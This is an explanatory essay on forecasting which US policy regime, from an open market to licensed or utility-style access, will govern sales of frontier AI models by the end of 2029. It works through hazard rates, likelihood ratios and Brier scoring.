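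None of these questions is about a duty to serve. Forecasters have estimated the odds of vetoes, licences, export orders and government takeovers, but may have seen little reason to ask about a duty to serve while Congress was debating licences. Utility access and the licensed utility therefore have no published odds, and a forecaster has to estimate both from the history of telephones, power stations and satellite images.

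## How to assign probabilities to each regime

Published forecasts do not cover all four regimes, so forecasters who want probabilities for them have to write new questions first. They then need a starting probability, which past regime changes can help them estimate, and a way to revise it as news arrives.

### Two questions for 31 December 2029

Each of the two tests that define the regimes can be written as a yes-or-no question. Both questions below concern a mid-sized insurer in California that buys hosted access and has no special standing with any government or developer. Naming a state makes clear in advance which state laws apply. California is a sensible choice because it already regulates frontier developers and has its own net neutrality law.

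- **Permission question.** On 31 December 2029, will a binding federal or California rule or order forbid at least one leading US developer to sell the insurer a new frontier model until the government has approved the model or the sale?
- **Duty question.** On 31 December 2029, will a binding federal or California rule or order oblige at least one leading US developer to sell hosted access to its best generally available model to every eligible business, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms?

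A "leading developer" is one of the three American companies whose public models score highest that day on Epoch AI's combined index. A "new frontier model" is a general-purpose model that is ready for sale and at least as capable as the best one the public can buy. The permission question covers unreleased models because a licence takes effect before release, so a question about models already on sale would miss any that officials had blocked.

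Voluntary schemes, which a company can lawfully refuse to join, do not count. That excludes the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 and the accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to meet further deadlines in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that missed a deadline would still be free to sell its models. If the Commerce Department responded to a missed deadline with an order, the order would count.

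People who think a licensing system already exists would disagree with this rule. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* takes that view, but it also complains that nobody knows what a company has to do to get a licence, and a panel can't check whether unwritten requirements are in force.

An order to a single company counts if the company is a leading developer and the order is in force on the date. An order that restricts only foreign users counts if it has caused ordinary American businesses to lose the model. Under these rules, the answer to the permission question would have been yes from 12 June 2026 until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The letter of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but the answer would still have been yes because the insurer was not on the list and Fable 5 was still unavailable. Counting single-company orders means that the market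 is labelled "licensed" even if two other leading developers sell freely. A forecaster who dislikes this can ask a stricter question about all three developers, and should give it a lower probability.

A rule that a court has suspended on the date does not count, because developers need not obey it. The FCC's 2024 broadband order, which a court suspended before it took effect, would not have counted. A rule that a judge has struck down but left in force during an appeal does count. If a judge has protected only the company that sued, the rule counts as long as it still binds another leading developer. Laws that have not yet taken effect do not count. Most of the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect 18 months after enactment, so it would have to become law by the end of June 2028 to count.

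These rules still leave cases that a question writer should settle in advance:

| In force on 31 December 2029 | Permission question | Duty question |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must submit models for testing but may sell them whatever the result | No | No |
| Developers must wait for a review that can end in a refusal | Yes | No |
| The government may block a dangerous model but has not blocked any | No | No |
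| Only versions without hacking safeguards need approval | No | No |
| Developers must treat similar customers alike but may keep a model in the laboratory | No | Yes |
| A court has ordered a developer to supply one named rival | No | No |
| The government subsidises customers, and developers may decline to take part | No | No |
| Developers must sell every approved model to all approved customers | Yes | Yes |

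A bill's label often doesn't show which row it belongs in. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026) that he wanted to make the order's voluntary cyber reviews mandatory through a bill that would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. That would be a permission requirement only if a developer couldn't sell its model until the review ended. The state laws on frontier models are easier to classify because none requires approval before a release.

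The duty question has to exclude civil-rights laws, because they already stop businesses from refusing customers because of their race and would make the answer yes today. It also has to exclude help for chosen customers. For example, the White House order of 2 June tells agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, but it does not oblige any developer to supply them.

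Three lawyers with no stake in the answer could decide both questions by majority, using evidence that is public by 30 June 2030. The six-month delay allows time for confidential "is informed" letters to become public. The questions should also avoid words that sound precise but aren't. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents a company must report.

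### Hazard rates from the historical record

A *hazard rate* is the chance that a change happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. To estimate one, a forecaster adds up the years in which the change could have happened and divides the number of changes by that total. The histories of nuclear energy, satellites, encryption, telephones and broadband give these figures:

| Change | Years in which it could have happened | Times it happened | Rate a year |
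|---|---|---|---|
| An open market gains a permission requirement | 150 | 0 | Below 2% |
| A permission requirement ends | 250 | 1 | 0.4% |
| An open market gains a duty to serve | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| A duty to serve ends | 208 | 4 | 1.9% |

The only permission requirement that ended was on encryption exports, in 2000. The three new duties to serve covered telephones in 1910 and fixed and mobile broadband in 2015.

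The true rate of new permission requirements could be as high as roughly 2% a year even though the count is zero, because at that rate 150 years without a change would still occur about one time in twenty. The other rates are almost as uncertain. Three new duties in 150 years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to almost 6% a year. The count of three treats the two kinds of broadband as separate cases, although the FCC changed both with one decision. Counting that decision once lowers the rate from 2% to 1.3%.

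The choice of technologies is a bigger problem than their number. Hardly any of the 150 open-market years come from a case like frontier AI, where private companies sold a dangerous technology freely before the government stepped in.

AI's own record is more relevant but too short to rule out much. The government imposed one binding permission requirement, the June order, in the four years after ChatGPT appeared, a rate of 25% a year. A true annual rate of 1% would produce at least one requirement in four years about 4% of the time, and a true rate of 60% would produce no more than one about 18% of the time.

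### A worked forecast

The inputs in this example are illustrative. They are round numbers for showing the method, and a forecaster should replace them.

Suppose that the government has a 20% chance of adopting a permission requirement in any year without one, and that an existing requirement has a 15% chance of ending in any year. The 20% is close to the rate for AI so far and at least ten times the rate in the older histories. At 15%, a requirement lasts a little under seven years on average. That is longer than the June order, which lasted 18 days, and shorter than the 50 years that the United States has licensed exports of communications satellites.

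Each year's probability follows from the previous one. If no requirement exists today, the chance of one at the end of 2027 is 20%. The chance at the end of 2028 is 33%, which is the sum of a 16% chance that a requirement is adopted that year (20% of the remaining 80%) and a 17% chance that one already in place at the end of 2027 survives (85% of 20%). The same step gives 41% for 2029. If the present system counts as a requirement, the probability starts at 100% and falls.

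The example assumes a 4% chance each year that a duty to serve is imposed, twice the historical rate, because advocates have already drafted legislation. It ignores repeal, which would matter little over three years. The chance that no duty is imposed within three years is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 88.5%, so the chance that one is imposed is 11.5%.

| At the end of | Permission requirement, if none exists today | Permission requirement, if the present system counts | Duty to serve |
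|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 85% | 4% |
| 2028 | 33% | 75% | 8% |
| 2029 | 41% | 69% | 11.5% |

The 41% and 69% figures differ only because of how December 2026 is described. Under the resolution rules above, the voluntary framework does not count, so 41% is the right starting point unless a confidential order exists. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that one does can use the weighted average of the two figures, 44%. With these rates, both columns move towards 57%, so the starting point would eventually stop mattering.

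When no requirement exists at the start, the adoption rate matters much more than the repeal rate. Lowering the repeal rate to the historical 0.4% a year raises the probability that a requirement is in force at the end from 41% to only 49%, while halving the adoption rate to 10% cuts it from 41% to 23%.

The fixed date also matters because an emergency order like the one in June is unlikely to be in force on any particular day. Two 18-day orders a year would cover only about a tenth of the calendar. Most of the 41% therefore has to come from a statute or from an order that officials leave in place. The probability that the government will impose a binding order at some point before 2030 is higher, and it matters more to businesses that need uninterrupted service.

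If the permission requirement and the duty to serve are independent, the probability of each of the four regimes is the product of two probabilities. The chance of neither requirement, for example, is 58.5% × 88.5%, or 52%. The other three figures in the next table's column for this case are calculated the same way, and the column adds up to 101% because of rounding.

### When one answer affects the other

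The two answers probably influence each other, though the direction is unclear. One bill could contain both rules, as the satellite law of 1984 did. A licensing system that kept new developers out would also strengthen the argument that licensed developers should have to serve everyone. An established developer might offer to serve everyone in exchange for protection from competition, as Theodore Vail did for Bell.

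But a Congress worried about misuse might not want to force developers to accept customers. The two rules also address different problems, and Congress may have time for only one major AI law.

The middle column of the table assumes a 20% chance of a duty to serve if a permission requirement exists, and the last column assumes 5%. Both columns keep the overall chances at 41% and 11.5%.

| Regime on 31 December 2029 | Independent | Duty likelier with licensing | Duty less likely with licensing |
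|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | 52% | 55% | 49% |
| Licensed access | 37% | 33% | 39% |
| Utility access | 7% | 3% | 9% |
| Licensed utility | 5% | 8% | 2% |

Dependence barely changes the ranking of the two most likely regimes, but it determines which of the two unlikely ones comes third. A forecaster who cares mainly about the open market can safely assume independence, but someone advising a company that hopes for guaranteed access under a licensing law can't safely do so, because the chance of a licensed utility ranges from 2% to 8% depending on the dependence assumed.

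The four regimes don't include state ownership or a ban on development. Giving those two outcomes a combined probability of 5% means multiplying each of the four probabilities by 0.95, which lowers the open market from 52% to 49%.

### Likelihood ratios and what to watch

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of news should change a forecast. It is the chance of seeing the news if the answer turns out to be yes, divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer turns out to be no. News that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast.

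The table gives the current reading of eight indicators and, for each, an event that would change it. The starting forecast already includes the current readings, so a forecaster should apply a ratio only when the event happens. The percentages in brackets are judgements of how likely the event is by the end of 2027 (November 2028 for elections) if the answer is yes and if it is no.

| Indicator | Reading in early December 2026 | Event to watch for | Regime it favours | Likelihood ratio |
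|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | Three frontier bills, none passed by either chamber | A licensing bill passes one chamber | Licensed access | Permission: 3 (45% to 15%) |
| Court rulings | No ruling on whether hosted access is an export | A court rules that it is not | Open market | Permission: 0.7 (7% to 10%) |
| Published rules | The government's testing framework is secret and voluntary | An agency proposes a binding review | Licensed access | Permission: 4 (20% to 5%) |
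| Incidents | Break-ins by models under test, no mass casualties | An attack with AI's help kills 50 people or does $1 billion of damage | Licensed access | Permission: 2.5 (10% to 4%) |
| Capability lag | Open models trail by four to seven months on hacking | The lag falls below two months | Open market | Permission: 0.6 (9% to 15%) |
| Prices | Routine work is far cheaper, but the best models still earn a premium | The leading developer raises prices for a year and keeps its customers | Utility access | Duty: 2 (20% to 10%) |
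| Refusals of service | Windsurf in 2025, Hugging Face in 2026 | A refusal does serious public harm, such as closing a hospital | Utility access | Duty: 3 (15% to 5%) |
| Elections | Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 | A candidate who promised AI licensing wins the presidency | Licensed access | Permission: 1.5 (45% to 30%) |

A bill gets a high likelihood ratio only once it reaches a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Committee approval is common enough that it hardly distinguishes a future with licensing from one without, so its ratio should be at most about 1.2. A bill's content matters too. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with a "duty of care". A duty of care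 concerns avoiding harm and, unlike a "duty to serve", would not require a developer to accept a customer.

A binding proposal from an agency has the highest ratio in the table because agencies rarely publish one without intending to finalize it. Publication of the existing framework would be much weaker evidence, with a ratio close to 1, because it could be either a step towards formal rules or a concession to critics who want transparency in a voluntary scheme.

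Two of the ratios are close to 1 for a different reason. Each event would push the forecast in both directions. A court ruling that hosted access is not an export would take away the power the Commerce Department used in June, but Congress might replace it with a clearer one. A shorter lag between closed and open models would make licensing less useful against hackers, but it could also frighten officials into controlling more models.

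The late date of the 2028 election limits its effect on which regime is in force by the end of 2029. Until January 2029, a licensing bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. A law with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would have to pass during Trump's term to be in force by the end of 2029, so a new president would mostly have to rely on executive orders or a law that took effect quickly. Candidates may still promise action earlier. In a *Transformer* poll summarised by Hashim and colleagues, voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

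### Updating after a vote in Congress

To apply a likelihood ratio, a forecaster converts the probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts back. The chance of a permission requirement at the end of 2029 is 41.45% before rounding, so the odds are 0.4145 to 0.5855, or 0.708 to 1. If the House passes a licensing bill, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 0.708 × 3, or 2.12 to 1. Dividing 2.12 by 3.12 gives a probability of 68%.

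If the chance of a duty to serve stays at 11.5% and remains independent of licensing, the bill raises the probability of licensed access from 37% to 60% and lowers that of an open market from 52% to 28%. The probability of a licensed utility rises from 5% to 8%, because the bill makes licensing more likely without making a duty to serve less likely.

The same ratio has a smaller effect on an unlikely outcome. If a hospital closed because a developer refused it service, the ratio of 3 in the table would raise the chance of a duty to serve from 11.5% to 28%, but the open market would remain the most likely regime.

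A forecaster also has to update when expected news doesn't arrive. In this example, the chance of a licensing bill passing one chamber by the end of 2027 is 45% if the country ends up with a requirement and 15% if it doesn't. The chances of no bill passing are 55% and 85%, a ratio of 0.65, so if none passes by then, the estimate would fall from 41% to 31%. If a forecaster raises the estimate when a bill passes but leaves it alone when none does, it will drift too high over time.

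### Scoring the forecast

After 31 December 2029 the forecaster can calculate a *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between each regime's probability and its outcome, counted as 1 for the regime that results and 0 for the other three. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

If licensed access results, the worked forecast, with its probabilities unrounded, scores as follows:

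- Open market: 0.518², or 0.268
- Licensed access: (1 − 0.367)², or 0.401
- Utility access: 0.067², or 0.005
- Licensed utility: 0.048², or 0.002

The total is 0.68. Someone who knew nothing and gave each regime 25% would score 0.75 whatever happened. The next table compares both scores with those of an overconfident forecaster who puts 90% on the open market, 8% on licensed access and 1% on each of the other two.

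| Regime that results | Worked forecast | Equal odds | 90% on the open market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Licensed access | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| Utility access | 1.27 | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| Licensed utility | 1.31 | 0.75 | 1.80 |

If the worked probabilities are correct, the overconfident forecaster's average Brier score would be 0.82, against 0.59 for the worked forecast (lower is better). The overconfident forecaster would still have a 52% chance of scoring better than the worked forecast, because that is the probability of an open market. Under Brier scoring, forecasters get the best average score by stating their honest probabilities.

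A single result in 2029 will be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Asking the same two questions about the end of 2027 and 2028 gives earlier feedback, though the answers won't be independent, because a law in force in 2028 will probably still be in force a year later. It also helps to score the permission question and the duty question separately. If only the four regimes are scored, a forecaster who expected licensed access gets no credit for being right about permission when the result is a licensed utility. Websites that score yes-or-no questions often square the error on only one of the two answers, which gives half the score of squaring both, so forecasters should check the method before comparing results.

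### Common errors

**Counting one event twice** makes forecasts too extreme. Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills 60 people and the House passes a licensing bill a month later. Applying both ratios from the table, 2.5 and 3, would raise the probability from 41% to 84%. But the attack also made the vote more likely, even if the bill goes no further. If the chance of a vote after such an attack is 60% with eventual licensing and 35% without, the vote's ratio falls to 1.7 and the correct probability is 75%.

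The June order can cause the same mistake. It led to Legion's lawsuit, a congressional hearing, several think-tank papers and a dozen prediction markets. A forecaster who treats each as fresh evidence of licensing is counting the same order many times, and the adoption rate already includes it once. Forecasters can also double-count the passage of time. If there is still no permission requirement at the end of 2027, the hazard model gives a 33% chance of one by the end of 2029. Lowering that further because Congress passed no bill in 2027 would count the same year twice.

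**Giving a mixed regime one label** hides differences that matter to customers. In late June 2026, Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone, approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, and anyone could still buy Anthropic's older models. "Licensed access" described the newest models correctly but the market as a whole poorly. Forecasters can avoid this by asking the permission question again for a foreign insurer, for models without hacking safeguards and for downloadable weights, and keeping the answers separate.

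The labels can also suggest more control than the rules impose. The 37% for licensed access includes laws under which officials would approve a model once for everyone, as most of the bills before Congress propose. The chance that officials pick the customers one by one is smaller and needs a separate estimate.

Calculating a probability from each historical record and averaging the results is better than trusting one analogy. The records that resemble AI more closely should get more weight. Trusting one analogy may be the most tempting error, because a single history is easy to remember and gives a clear answer. A forecaster could conclude from satellite images alone that permission requirements last for decades, or from telephones alone that governments never impose them on a private service.

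In the worked example, if the chance of a new permission requirement is 2% a year, the upper limit from the older histories, the probability that one is in force at the end of 2029 is 5%. If the chance is 25% a year, the rate from AI's four years, the probability is 49%. Both figures assume that requirements end at a rate of 15% a year. A forecaster who trusted the two records equally would start from 27%, well below 41%, and the higher figure depends heavily on the one letter the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June 2026.
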